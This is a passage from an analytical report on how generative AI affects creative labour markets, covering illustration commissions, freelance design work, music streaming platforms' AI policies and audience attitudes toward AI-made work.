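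These figures don't directly measure income. In the 2025 version, an image counted as sold if somebody had bought it at least once, so an image used by a thousand subscribers counted the same as one used by a single subscriber.

The finding on variety has changed. In 2025 Goldberg and Lam reported that variety had risen by 28 to 35 percent. According to the 2026 abstract, AI images are heavily concentrated in a few kinds of picture, which may limit their value to buyers. A subscriber who can already choose from 50 generated sunsets gains little from another. Artists who didn't use AI moved into niches.

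### Attention on Pixiv

Most pictures on Pixiv were already free, so AI could not lower their price. Illustrators competed for attention, which they could later turn into subscriptions and commissions. Within weeks of NovelAI's launch, about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4 percent of comics. The generator drew a character's hair or clothes differently each time, which matters much more in a comic with many panels than in a single picture.

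Kim and colleagues used this difference to compare illustrators with comic artists across more than 10 million posts from April 2021 to March 2023. They included only people who had posted before the launch. Relative to comic artists, illustrators posted 10.1 percent fewer works a month afterward. Each illustration also received about 30 percent fewer bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures they like.

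The effect was uneven, with the most productive 1 percent of illustrators cutting their posts by about 15 percent while the less productive half posted 7 percent more. Kim and colleagues suggest that beginners may have used AI for sketches or details without labeling the work as AI-generated. Studies that follow only popular artists have found declines of 21 to 38 percent, which probably overstate the effect on illustrators as a whole.

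Competition from AI pictures seems to explain at least part of the decline. Much of the art on Pixiv is fan art, and people used generators far more for some series and games than for others. Bookmarks fell most for illustrators who drew the characters that AI users favored. The link between AI competition and the number of posts was weaker and could be due to chance. Illustrators who faced the most AI competition began to draw characters from a wider range of series and to avoid the tags most common on AI pictures.

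In the study, commercial illustrators' posting fell 14.3 percent relative to that of commercial comic artists, while the equivalent gap among non-commercial creators was 9.4 percent. Judging from the study's coefficients, the commercial gap was larger because commercial comic artists had started posting more. Commercial illustrators' output appears to have held up about 6 percent better than that of other illustrators.

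### Freelance jobs for businesses

The typical client on general freelance sites is a business that needs a usable picture and doesn't care much about owning an original drawing. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, a study of 1.4 million job listings from July 2021 to July 2023, found that image generators reduced listings for image work by 17 percent. According to The Decoder, this covered graphic designers and 3D modelers, so the figure doesn't measure illustration alone.

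The loss looks smaller from the freelancers' side. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork, a large American site, until April 2023. After DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out, those in design, image editing and art got 2.1 percent fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less affected fields and earned 5.2 percent less, which is about $10 of the roughly $200 the average freelancer made there each month. Experience and good reviews gave no protection. The sample leaves out anyone who had closed their account by April 2023, who may have lost the most.

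Not every early study agrees. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) cites 2023 research by Jing Liu and colleagues that found much less disruption in image work, perhaps because image generators could do so little then.

All these results are now dated. The best recent figures are in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork that sorts ChatGPT conversations and Upwork job posts into the same categories.

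| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art and illustration | 5.91% | 1.10% | −0.14 points |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 2.30% | 10.47% | −0.14 points |
| Video and animation | 1.02% | 9.98% | +1.38 points |

Illustration's share of job posts fell from 1.24 to 1.10 percent, about a ninth, in one year. The same loss of 0.14 points is proportionally small for graphic design, a much larger category. Requests for art are far more common relative to design on ChatGPT than in Upwork job posts, which fits the idea that clients now make some pictures themselves. But many of those requests must come from people who would never have hired anyone. Both companies also gain from the report's message that businesses still need freelancers. The report gives only shares, so the number of illustration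 jobs could have risen or fallen.

Video and animation's share of posts grew by about a sixth. The category includes video editing, so the growth may have little to do with animators. But it suggests that clients still pay people for work with many steps, even when a model can do some of them.

### Bargaining with a machine in reserve

A client can pay less without using AI. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with freelancers in Bangladesh. One said clients explained their low offers with "I can do this with AI, too." The freelancers had an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars. Sajjad Hossain, a 24-year-old student, gave up graphic design for academic writing because basic tasks no longer paid well.

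Self-publishing gave authors more bargaining power with publishers because they had another way to publish. Image generators shift bargaining power to the client, who now has an alternative to hiring an illustrator, so the illustrator's fee can fall even if the client never generates a picture.

Clients sometimes overestimate how good AI pictures are. Lamia Siddiqua, a graphic designer, told the interviewers that many clients now send an AI picture as their brief, which she then has to redo. These clients still need a designer, but because the picture cost them almost nothing, they may expect the rest of the work to be cheap.

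### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what buyers want in each market.

| Market | What the buyer wants | What could adjust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mihuashi commissions | A particular character, drawn to order | The price | Many more orders at about half the price |
| Stock images | Any picture that fits a search | The number of sales per artist | More sales overall, fewer for non-AI artists |
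| Pixiv | Something to look at, usually free | Attention | Fewer bookmarks per illustration |
| Upwork | A picture that does a job | Whether to hire at all | Fewer listings |

Someone who wants a drawing of a character they invented has to describe the character to an artist and ask for corrections. In 2022, an image generator could speed up that work but couldn't easily change the character's sleeve without changing the face. A journalist who needs a picture of a woman at a gas pump can use any suitable one and has no reason to prefer a particular artist.

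Prices matter too. On Mihuashi, orders rose by nearly 2 percent for each 1 percent fall in price, so revenue rose. The stock image site charges the same for every picture, and Pixiv mostly charges nothing, so human artists on those sites could not attract new buyers by lowering their prices.

The studies also agree more than their headlines suggest. The number of sales rose on the stock site too, and the harm appears only when Goldberg and Lam separate out the artists who did not use AI. Without the labels that make this separation possible, their study would have reported a thriving market. Mihuashi's data don't allow the same separation, so the study of that site may have missed artists who lost out.

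Illustrators' commissions are probably less protected now than they were in 2022. Newer tools can regenerate one part of a picture and keep a character consistent, as the makers of *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* did in their film. A client who then had to hire someone for corrections can now make many of them alone.

### What illustrators report

Surveys suggest that a substantial minority of illustrators have lost work. *Brave New World?*, a British report of January 2026, came from a coalition that, according to Creative Boom, includes the Society of Authors and the Association of Illustrators. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* reports that 37 percent of the Society's illustrators say AI has reduced their earnings, and 26 percent say they have had commissions cancelled or redirected.

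Those figures appear to be older than the report. They match a 2024 survey of 787 members of the Society, in which a quarter of illustrators had lost work, according to WritersServices. Most of the 787 were not illustrators, so the percentages for illustrators are based on a much smaller group. MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse* (2026) gives a higher figure from the new report, in which a third of illustrators had lost commissions. That figure may come from a different survey.

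In Japan, about 12 percent of creatives said AI had cost them income, according to a Freelance League of Japan survey summarized in *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* (2026). The group included manga artists, illustrators and other creatives. Many said that clients wanted lower fees and faster work.

People who have lost work have more reason to answer such surveys, which can greatly inflate the results. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that about 600 of the estimated 3,000 members of Britain's Association of Photographers replied to a survey. If none of the other 2,400 had lost work, the share among all members would be 12 percent. The respondents also reported that their income had risen by 10 percent in a year, so losing work to AI doesn't always mean earning less overall.

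The Association of Illustrators has been running its own survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, in 2026. The survey's introduction mentions reduced fees, shorter deadlines and imitation of artists' styles, which may encourage illustrators with those problems to take part.

Survey results on earnings are less alarming but still discouraging. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) covers a survey of 1,500 illustrators worldwide by the directory Hireillo. The survey found that income growth was declining, though this could have many causes.

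American data show little damage so far. In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, the economist Christos Makridis compared artistic occupations with more and less exposure to AI and found little sign of lower earnings through 2023, with mixed results for employment. However, he measured exposure to language models, which is a weak indicator for a job that consists of drawing. Adobe, which sells image generators, reports in *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) that American job postings for creative professionals rose over six months. Those postings are for employees and don't include the freelance commissions that most surveys of illustrators cover.

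### New makers of illustrated work

Some real writers are in the same position as the one in the earlier example who expected to sell 200 picture books, and so are some makers of small games and comic authors who can't draw. Nobody seems to have counted how many have released work they could not otherwise have afforded to make. The growth in cheap personal orders on Mihuashi shows plenty of unmet demand for pictures, but those clients wanted pictures for themselves, not for something they meant to sell.

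The closest thing to a count of new makers comes from Pixiv. Of the illustrators who joined in the six months after NovelAI's launch, 23,145 posted mainly AI pictures and 109,495 did not. Those in the AI group each posted about 15 works a month, roughly ten times as many as established illustrators, and newcomers made about 90 percent of all AI pictures on the site. Fewer than 0.5 percent of established illustrators posted mainly AI work. Some of the newcomers may have been established illustrators with second accounts, so the two groups may overlap.

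Among recent works by people who were already on Pixiv, AI illustrations received only about 16 percent fewer bookmarks a month than other illustrations, so viewers did not ignore them. Bookmarks measure popularity rather than income, but earning money on Pixiv starts with being popular there.

Comic authors may have more to gain. A comic needs many pictures, and drawing them pays badly. In a British survey of 689 cartoonists, almost 90 percent of those with income from traditional publishers made less than the living wage of £22,308 from comics, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *Cartooning International*. A writer with a script can rarely pay an artist properly for 100 pages. In 2022, most AI users stayed out of comics because the tools couldn't keep characters consistent, but China's AI comic dramas now keep them recognizable through entire series. Kim and colleagues could treat comic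 artists as largely unaffected, but these artists probably face much more competition today.

Illustrators can also use the tools for larger projects of their own. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing site and found that artists who adopted image generators became more productive. Their most original works became more original, while their average work became less so. This resembles the random long tail. But the artists chose whether to adopt AI, and producing more pictures doesn't mean they finished larger works.

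An illustrator who fine-tunes a model on their own drawings could make a long comic or a short animated film without waiting for a publisher or studio to pay for it. That would be disintermediation in the same sense as for musicians. It would also replace a client's fee with whatever readers or viewers will pay, and an illustrator who has always worked on commission may have no audience to sell to.

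## Platforms and AI companies as the new intermediaries

When making and delivering a work cost almost nothing, anyone can do both, and the main obstacle becomes M, the cost of getting noticed. Illustrators without an audience face this obstacle, as do most self-released musicians. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026), streaming services held 253 million tracks at the end of 2025 and received another 106,000 a day. Nearly half of the 253 million had fewer than ten streams that year. About 0.2 percent had between 1 million and 50 million streams each, and these accounted for half of all listening.

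Labels used to promote records through many separately owned radio stations and stores. Today a handful of platforms both sell the music and decide which songs to recommend. These platforms are new intermediaries, and so are the distributors and AI companies that creators come to depend on after bypassing a label, publisher or studio.

### How a song reaches a big playlist

An artist can submit one unreleased song at a time to Spotify's playlist editors. Spotify also puts the song on a personalized list for the artist's followers. The editors test songs on smaller playlists and move the promising ones to larger playlists.

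Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, estimated what a place on the largest playlists was worth in 2017. They assumed a song's popularity normally changes gradually, so they attributed a sudden jump on the day a song joined a playlist to the playlist itself. On October 5, for example, the editors added Kane Brown's "What Ifs" to Today's Top Hits, a list with 18.5 million followers. The song's American streams rose by roughly 100,000 a day, then fell by about as much when the editors removed it four weeks later.

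Averaged over many songs, the list added 3.052 daily streams for every million streams in a year's worldwide total of 85,047 million, or about 260,000 a day. Songs stayed on the list for 74.4 days at a time, and a few returned, for an average of 1.004 stays:

3.052 × 85,047 × 74.4 × 1.004 ≈ 19.4 million extra streams

At $3.97 per thousand streams, that is about $77,000. An earlier version of the study, *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery* (2018), valued the same place at $116,000 to $163,000. It estimated nearly the same number of extra streams, so it must have used a higher payment per stream.

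| Playlist | How songs get on | Extra streams | Value at $3.97 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¡Viva Latino! | Editors choose | About 50 million | $200,000 |
| Today's Top Hits | Editors choose | 19.4 million | $77,000 |
| New Music Friday, US, first place | Editors choose | About 14 million | $56,000 |
| RapCaviar | Editors choose | About 10 million | $40,000 |
| Global Top 50 | Automatic, by streams | About 3 million | $12,000 |

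New Music Friday matters most to newcomers, because many of its songs have no audience yet. The other lists mostly feature songs that are already popular. Some of the extra streams presumably came at the expense of other songs. The figures are also nine years old, and this method can't measure personalized lists, because they differ for every listener.

Spotify's editors ran 24 of the 25 most-followed playlists, and their lists had more than three-quarters of the top 1,000 playlists' followers. This power also helped independent labels. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen (2024) found in *Platform Power Struggle* that independent labels' share of the promotion on new-music playlists rose from 38 percent in late 2017 to 55 percent in early 2020. Spotify could test far more songs than a radio station could, so it found more independent songs worth promoting.

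Massey University's *Spotify Wrapped ghosted NZ music again* mentions criticism of Spotify's Discovery Mode, in which artists accept lower royalties in return for promotion. Spotify keeps 30 percent of the recording royalties from the streams it promotes, so an artist needs 43 percent more of those streams to earn as much as before. Artists pay nothing upfront, which helps those without savings, but if most of their competitors join too, they may give up the 30 percent and gain few listeners.

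### Online bookstores and video feeds

Amazon ranks books largely by recent sales and recommends titles that buyers of similar books bought, so a book that sells well in its first days becomes easier to find, which brings more sales. Amazon also sells advertising space in its search results. Coral Hart, the romance author with 21 pen names, told The Guardian that the algorithm favors authors who can produce a new book at least once a month, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). Amazon doesn't publish its formula, so this is one author's impression.

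YouTube's engineers described their recommendation system in 2016. One model narrowed millions of videos to a few hundred that might interest a viewer, and another ranked those by how long the viewer would probably watch. An animator who needs twelve weeks to draw a minute of film gives the system very little to recommend. AI could let the animator release more often, which may matter as much as the lower cost.

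### Rules that decide what people see and who gets paid

Platforms accept almost anything at first, but they increasingly decide afterward what to pay for, recommend or delete.

| Date | Company | Rule | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Amazon | At most three new Kindle titles a day | Preventing abuse |
| April 2024 | Spotify | No recording royalties for tracks under 1,000 streams a year | Tiny payments often never reach artists |
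| 2025 | Deezer | No recommendations for fully AI-generated tracks | Fraud and dilution of royalties |
| July 2025 | YouTube | Clearer ban on earning money from mass-produced videos | Rewarding original work |
| January 2026 | Bandcamp | No music made wholly or substantially by AI | Keeping the site for human musicians |
| July 2026 | Deezer | Deletion of AI tracks that are used for fraud or go unplayed for six months | Protecting artists' rights |
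| September 2026 | Amazon | At most two new titles per format a week | Limiting the flood of AI books |
| September 2026 | Spotify | No recommendations for "AI Personas" by default | Listeners dislike fake human artists |

Fraud is the best argument for such rules. The law firm Venable (2026) describes a North Carolina musician who pleaded guilty to using bots to stream hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times. The scheme brought in more than $8 million, most of which would otherwise have gone to other musicians.

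According to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*, tracks below the 1,000-stream threshold earned an average of three cents a month, while distributors typically charge $1 to $20 for a withdrawal. Royalties for these tracks totaled tens of millions of dollars a year. Spotify now divides that money among the other tracks, which raises their royalties by 0.5 percent, or about $37 for an artist whose music generates $7,300 and $50,000 for one whose music generates $10 million. A track also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify keeps secret to make cheating harder. A track can therefore pass 1,000 streams and still earn nothing, and the musician won't know how many more listeners it needs.

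Believe, which owns TuneCore, objects that payment models of this kind take money from rising artists and give it to established ones. CREATe's *Rethinking Royalties* (2023) asks what would stop Spotify from raising the threshold, which some people in the industry now want. If the threshold were 10,000 streams, an artist with a 12-song album would lose almost $480 a year if each song fell just short, enough to matter to a beginner.

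Amazon limits how much people publish but lets them use AI. When it introduced a limit of three titles a day, it said it had not "seen a spike in our publishing numbers" and would allow exceptions, Publishers Weekly reported. That still allowed more than 1,000 titles a year. *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026) links the newer limit to AI-generated books. This limit allows 104 titles a year in each format, which would slow down somebody who releases 200 novels a year from one account, but not a novelist who writes one a month. Authors must also tell Amazon about AI-generated text, images and translations. *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (Entangled Text, 2026) compared the current rule with 94 archived copies and found the same wording since September 2023, despite a newsletter's claim that Amazon had tightened it.

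Deezer has gone further, keeping more than 42 million AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations by August 2026, according to Wendel. It also promised to add a setting by the end of the year that lets users remove these tracks from their search results. Keeping tracks out of recommendations makes the deletion rule in Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) harsher, because a track that Deezer never recommends is much more likely to go six months without a play.

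Spotify's AI Persona badge is for profiles whose name and pictures appear to show a realistic person who doesn't exist. Spotify says the badge is "not about how the music was made". Xania Monet, the fictional singer whose lyrics Telisha Jones writes, seems to fit the description. If Jones released the same AI-generated songs under her own name and photograph, the badge would presumably not apply. Artists can appeal the badge, and people who follow an AI persona may still get its songs in their recommendations.

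Spotify also removes what it considers spam. Paul (2026), in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*, reports that the company has taken down more than 75 million tracks and stopped recommending another 50 million. But Spotify's *FIGHTING IMPERSONATION, SPAM, AND DECEPTION* gave the same 75 million figure in September 2025, for the previous 12 months, so the 2026 update may repeat an old number. These tracks may not all be AI-generated, because Spotify also counts duplicates and artificially short tracks as spam.

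Among other music services, Tidal allows almost completely AI-generated music but pays nothing for it. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, writes that Apple Music and Amazon Music rely mainly on distributors to label AI music and prove that the training data was used with consent.

YouTube allows AI videos and pays for them if they are original enough, though creators must label realistic synthetic scenes. To share in advertising revenue, a channel also needs 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million views of short vertical videos in 90 days. An animator with a single five-minute film would need 48,000 full views to reach 4,000 hours.

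### Why a platform might restrict AI work anyway

Even without fraud, a flood of AI work can reduce a platform's own income. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, shows this with a model in which a share p of the audience wants each kind of work and a share q of the available works is of that kind. The platform's revenue is proportional to

the sum of p^α × q^(1−α) over all kinds of work

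where α lies between 0 and 1. Revenue is highest when supply matches demand.

Suppose half the readers want romance and half want westerns, and α is 0.5. If generated books raise the share of romances to 90 percent of all books, the sum falls from 1 to about 0.89, and the platform loses 11 percent of its revenue. A western now earns three times as much as a romance, but writing one by hand may still cost too much. Chaimanowong proposes that the platform pay creators extra for valuable work, which would encourage more people to make it by hand. The platform would not need an AI detector, so it couldn't penalize a human by mistake. The model assumes that people who use AI put no effort into steering it, so it describes mass-produced books better than *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*.

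### Human newcomers who look like spam

Deezer says its detector wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks. If human musicians upload about as many tracks as AI users do, the detector could still wrongly flag up to nine tracks a day, or about 3,300 a year. A well-known musician could complain publicly and probably get the mistake corrected, but a beginner might not find out why nobody was hearing their song.

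Spotify's "Verified by Spotify" badge for human artists creates a similar problem. Spotify looks for evidence such as concert dates, merchandise and consistent listening, according to Slashdot's *Spotify Adds 'Verified' Badges To Distinguish Human Artists From AI*. Someone who has just recorded their first song in a bedroom may have none of these. Spotify says the badge covers more than 99 percent of the artists that people actively search for, but hardly anyone searches for beginners.

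Mistakes can be much more serious on Amazon. *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors* (Umstattd, 2026) describes authors who lose their accounts after an email that is vague or gives no explanation. All their books disappear from the store, and Amazon may withhold the royalties it owes them. A publisher can drop an author too, but it doesn't usually remove all of the author's books overnight.

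Geudens (2026) objects in *Music platforms are betting on human slop* that a label meant to inform listeners now helps decide who gets an audience, and that platforms can already penalize spam and bad music directly. This objection is strong in a case like Jones's, where radio stations chose to play the song, but weaker for mass uploads, which can waste many listeners' time before enough of them skip the songs. The Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated band, got millions of streams within weeks partly because Spotify recommended its songs, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). Those recommendations could have gone to human beginners.

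### Renting the tool

A musician who bought a Portastudio could keep recording with it for decades, whatever its maker, TEAC, did later. Most leading video and music generators run on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can change the price or the rules at any time. It can also withdraw the generator, as OpenAI did with Sora while *Critterz* was in production.

Users of the music generator Udio had a similar experience in October 2025. After settling a lawsuit with Universal Music, Udio stopped letting users download their songs. When they complained, it gave them 48 hours to download their work, including albums they had paid to make.

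If a generator shuts down, creators still have any finished work they have downloaded. Unfinished work is at greater risk, especially a series that needs the same characters in every episode. Another generator can use the same script and reference pictures but will draw the faces slightly differently. Creators may also be unable to move a fine-tuned model off the old supplier's computers.

Competition makes this less of a problem. Higgsfield offers models from several developers, so its customers can switch between them without learning a new system, and developers who raise prices risk losing customers. Renting also gives subscribers better models without new equipment, whereas musicians with a four-track recorder had to buy another machine to get more tracks.

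Open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, offer more protection. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy, as the leak of NovelAI's image generator showed. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Wan 2.2, a family of video models, under a license that allows commercial use. The smallest version can make a five-second clip in about nine minutes on a good gaming computer. At *Hell Grind*'s rate of 64 attempts per shot, one shot would take nearly ten hours, and a minute of film with ten shots would take four days. A patient amateur could make a short film this way.

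The protection has limits because a downloaded model doesn't improve, and the company that released it may not make the next one available to download. Alibaba launched Wan 2.5 in September 2025 only as a hosted service. An amateur could still use the older version but might struggle to compete with people who pay for the newer one.

### ByteDance at every step

ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and the drama app Hongguo, sells the tool and also controls access to the audience. A creator of AI dramas can deal with it at almost every stage:

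| Stage | What ByteDance provides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Web novels from its Fanqie app | The producer, if it licenses one |
| Production | The video model Seedance | The producer |
| Release | Hongguo and Douyin | Viewers, mostly by watching advertisements |
| Promotion | Advertising that brings a series more viewers | The producer |
| Income | A share of the revenue | ByteDance |

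The one-person series *Guixu* had a computing bill of about 192,000 yuan. At the rates of late 2026, 100 million views would earn its maker 50,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the maker had bought all the computing from ByteDance and released the series only on ByteDance's apps, the company would have received roughly two to four times as much from the maker as it paid out, and kept its share of the advertising revenue. Much of the 192,000 yuan would have covered ByteDance's chip and electricity costs.

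ByteDance can therefore earn money from a series that loses money for its producer. If it also sells advertising to the producer, it can profit from the competition for viewers that its own apps create. A record label that paid for an album usually lost money when the album failed, so it had reason to choose carefully and promote what it chose. ByteDance takes a comparable risk only on the relatively few series it finances through Hongguo.

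ByteDance has reasons to treat creators well. Viewers will leave an app full of bad dramas, and producers can move to Kuaishou, a rival with its own video model, Kling, and a large video app. But Kuaishou also sells advertising, and producers who switch would still rely on one company for both the tool and the audience.

The same combination exists in the West. Google makes the video model Veo, owns YouTube and sells the advertising on it. Spotify is adding a tool that lets fans make AI remixes and covers. Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026) reports that artists who choose to take part will earn royalties from these remixes and covers. Spotify will supply the tool, recommend the music and divide the revenue.

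### One dependence for another

Creators still have good reasons to prefer this arrangement to a label or studio. They don't need anyone's permission to release a work, and they normally keep their rights, so they can sell the same song on every service at once. A record contract could bind a musician for years and leave the label owning the recordings. The minimum-stream rule costs a failed artist a few dollars, whereas rejection by every label once meant that the public never heard the music. The growth in independent labels' share of Spotify's new-music promotion also suggests that Spotify was more open to outsiders than radio had been.

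But keeping the rights doesn't bring an audience or much bargaining power. A musician with a contract can sue a label that breaks it, while a platform can change its terms for everyone at once. And when musicians release a song themselves, nobody else has money at stake in its success.

The companies that made the bypass possible don't always stay independent either. Hypebot's *New Report Asks Who Owns the Systems Behind Indie Music* (2026) describes a report by the research company STVDIO that puts independent music at 46.7 percent of global recorded music revenue. It also notes that Sony has bought the distributors The Orchard and AWAL. The music business educator Snyder says even CD Baby now belongs to Universal. An artist can own every recording and still depend on a company owned by a major label to deliver the files and collect the money. Secretly Distribution, which supported the STVDIO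 report, competes with those companies and so has an interest in this argument, but the purchases are a matter of record.

Dependence on these companies matters more for some creators than for others. A bedroom musician can change distributors and stay on every streaming service. A novelist is tied to Amazon for as long as the e-book is enrolled in Kindle Unlimited. The maker of an AI drama may need the same company to generate the pictures and to reach viewers, which is a weaker position than the musician's or the novelist's.

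Creators can reduce their dependence on platforms by collecting fans' contact details. The singer Mitski got more than 200,000 fans to join a mailing list by announcing tours on Instagram, according to the STVDIO report. No platform can change the ranking of an email, but Mitski was already famous and needed Instagram to build the list.

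## Whether audiences care who made the work

A common objection to comparing generative AI with home recording is that listeners are loyal to particular musicians, and a fully AI-generated song has no singer for them to go and see. People joined Mitski's mailing list to hear from Mitski, and emails from another singer with similar songs would not have interested them much. Along with the recording, bedroom musicians gave listeners a particular voice and a life story, such as Justin Vernon's three months in a cabin. Listeners could later buy a concert ticket or a T-shirt.

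### Income from concerts and fans

Musicians earn more from performing than from recordings. Statista's *Share of music artist income worldwide in 2014, by source* (2015) gives an estimate by the research company MIDiA that 9 percent of artists' income came from music sales and about 54 percent from live music. TorrentFreak's *Sound Recording Just 6% of Average Musician’s Income* covers a survey of more than 5,000 American musicians, in which 28 percent of income came from live performance and 6 percent from recordings. Touring stars probably explain much of the difference, because they account for a large part of the worldwide total but have little effect on an average across individual musicians.

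Those figures are more than ten years old, but most musicians still seem to earn little from recordings. *Musicians at work in the platform and AI era* (de Rijk and Prey, 2026) surveyed 1,198 musicians in Brazil, Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria and South Korea. Only 44 percent said what share of their income came from streaming, and more than half of those put it at 5 percent or less. Reliable totals for merchandise and fan subscriptions are harder to find, because musicians sell them through many shops and sites.

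The musicians in the survey behave as if fans want contact with a person. A third spend more than half an hour a day communicating with their audiences, and 89 percent use no software to automate it.

An AI act that can't tour therefore gives up a large source of revenue, though perhaps not much profit. Hypebot's *Musicians struggle to profit from live shows* reports a 2024 survey of 1,700 bands, solo artists and DJs in which 72 percent made no profit from touring. The objection that AI can't tour also applies less to books, since most readers never meet the novelist.

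### What listeners say about AI music

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, including 6,672 who use music streaming services. Wendel (2026) published the results that November in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| All AI music should carry a label, including AI-assisted music | 80% |
| Fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods | 69% |
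| It is unacceptable for a favorite artist to make a full track with little human involvement | 54% |
| It is acceptable for a favorite artist to produce, mix or master tracks with AI | 45% |
| Would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once, out of curiosity (streaming users) | 61% |
| Would like to filter out fully AI-generated music (streaming users) | 41% |

Nearly half of the respondents accept AI for producing, mixing and mastering, jobs that home studios also took from professionals. People object more when AI replaces the artist. Attitudes vary a lot by country. In Brazil, 61 percent agreed that AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35 percent overall and 37 percent in the United States, where agreement fell 17 points in a year. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports similar unease in a survey by the data company Luminate,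 though about a third of those surveyed were indifferent.

Listeners' playlists don't match these attitudes very well. In the Ipsos survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. But of about 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, 57 percent already had at least one such track. These are different groups of people, but if they were alike, at least 31 percent of listeners would have an AI-generated track while believing they had none, because the sum of 74 and 57 exceeds 100 by 31.

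Detection errors can't easily explain the 57 percent. If Deezer's detector wrongly flagged one human-made track in 10,000, the highest rate the company admits to, the typical library would need about 8,400 songs for false alarms alone to produce that figure. But a listener needs only one AI track among hundreds to be counted, and may have added it as part of somebody else's playlist. The figure shows that many people don't notice AI music, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if they knew.

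Deezer also has a commercial interest in these results, because it licenses its detector to other companies. SoundGuys reports that Deezer has applied for patents on the technology and that Billboard uses it to check chart songs. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026) covered the survey and Deezer's forthcoming filter together on the day the survey came out. Ipsos collected the answers, so they are probably genuine, but the playlist figure comes entirely from Deezer's own data.

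### The same work under two labels

Surveys ask about AI work in general, but people may react differently to a particular song or story. Experimenters can test those reactions by giving everyone the same work and changing only its stated origin.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Everyone first read a biography of Brown. Half then believed that he had written the story, while the researchers told the other half that ChatGPT had. Those told it was ChatGPT's rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, so the average reader among them liked it less than about 61 percent of the other group did.

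To measure what the story was worth to readers, the researchers also stopped it halfway and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending. They then drew a price at random, and readers who had offered at least that much could pay the drawn price and read on. Under these rules, readers had nothing to gain by misstating the amount. The two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents. About 37 percent of readers said they would pay more for human writing, but even among them the label made no significant difference to the offers.

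Readers halfway through a story want to know how it ends, so the label might matter more when they are deciding whether to start. The experiment also can't rule out a modest effect on payment, up to 0.18 standard deviations.

The results were different for songs. In *When Music is Made by AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) played human-made and AI-generated songs to 1,248 German-speaking listeners. Those who didn't know the origin slightly preferred the AI songs but valued both kinds equally. When told that AI had composed a song, people liked it less and were willing to pay less for it. This effect came mainly from pop listeners, according to the researchers' summary, *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026). In a separate study of electronic dance music, the label did not lower ratings. This fits the idea that listeners care about the person behind the music,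 since pop songs usually present a singer with feelings and a story, while dance music often has no singer.

Studies of pop music have had mixed results. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias in new pop music* describes an experiment in which the label had no negative effect, but the experiment had only 64 participants, all students.

Being told whether a human or an AI made a work seems to change the meaning people see in it more than how pleasant they find it. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) played 300 Americans eight instrumental clips, each labeled, sometimes falsely, as composed by a human or an AI. Listeners imagined a story 57 percent of the time when the label named a human and 50 percent when it named an AI, regardless of who had composed the clip. In *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, a meta-analysis of many earlier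 studies, Alwin de Rooij found that knowing AI was involved had a small negative effect on viewers' feelings about a picture and a moderate negative effect on the meaning they saw in it.

### Guessing who made it

Outside experiments, work often has no label, and people must decide for themselves whether a human made it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed a test in which 11,123 people recruited through a popular blog judged which of 50 pictures were made by humans. AI had made 26 of them. The median participant got 60 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

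Participants also named a favorite picture, which they judged to be human-made 76.6 percent of the time. Other people judged the same pictures human-made only 54.6 percent of the time. Perhaps people enjoy a picture more when they think a person made it, or perhaps they assume that a person made anything they enjoy. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

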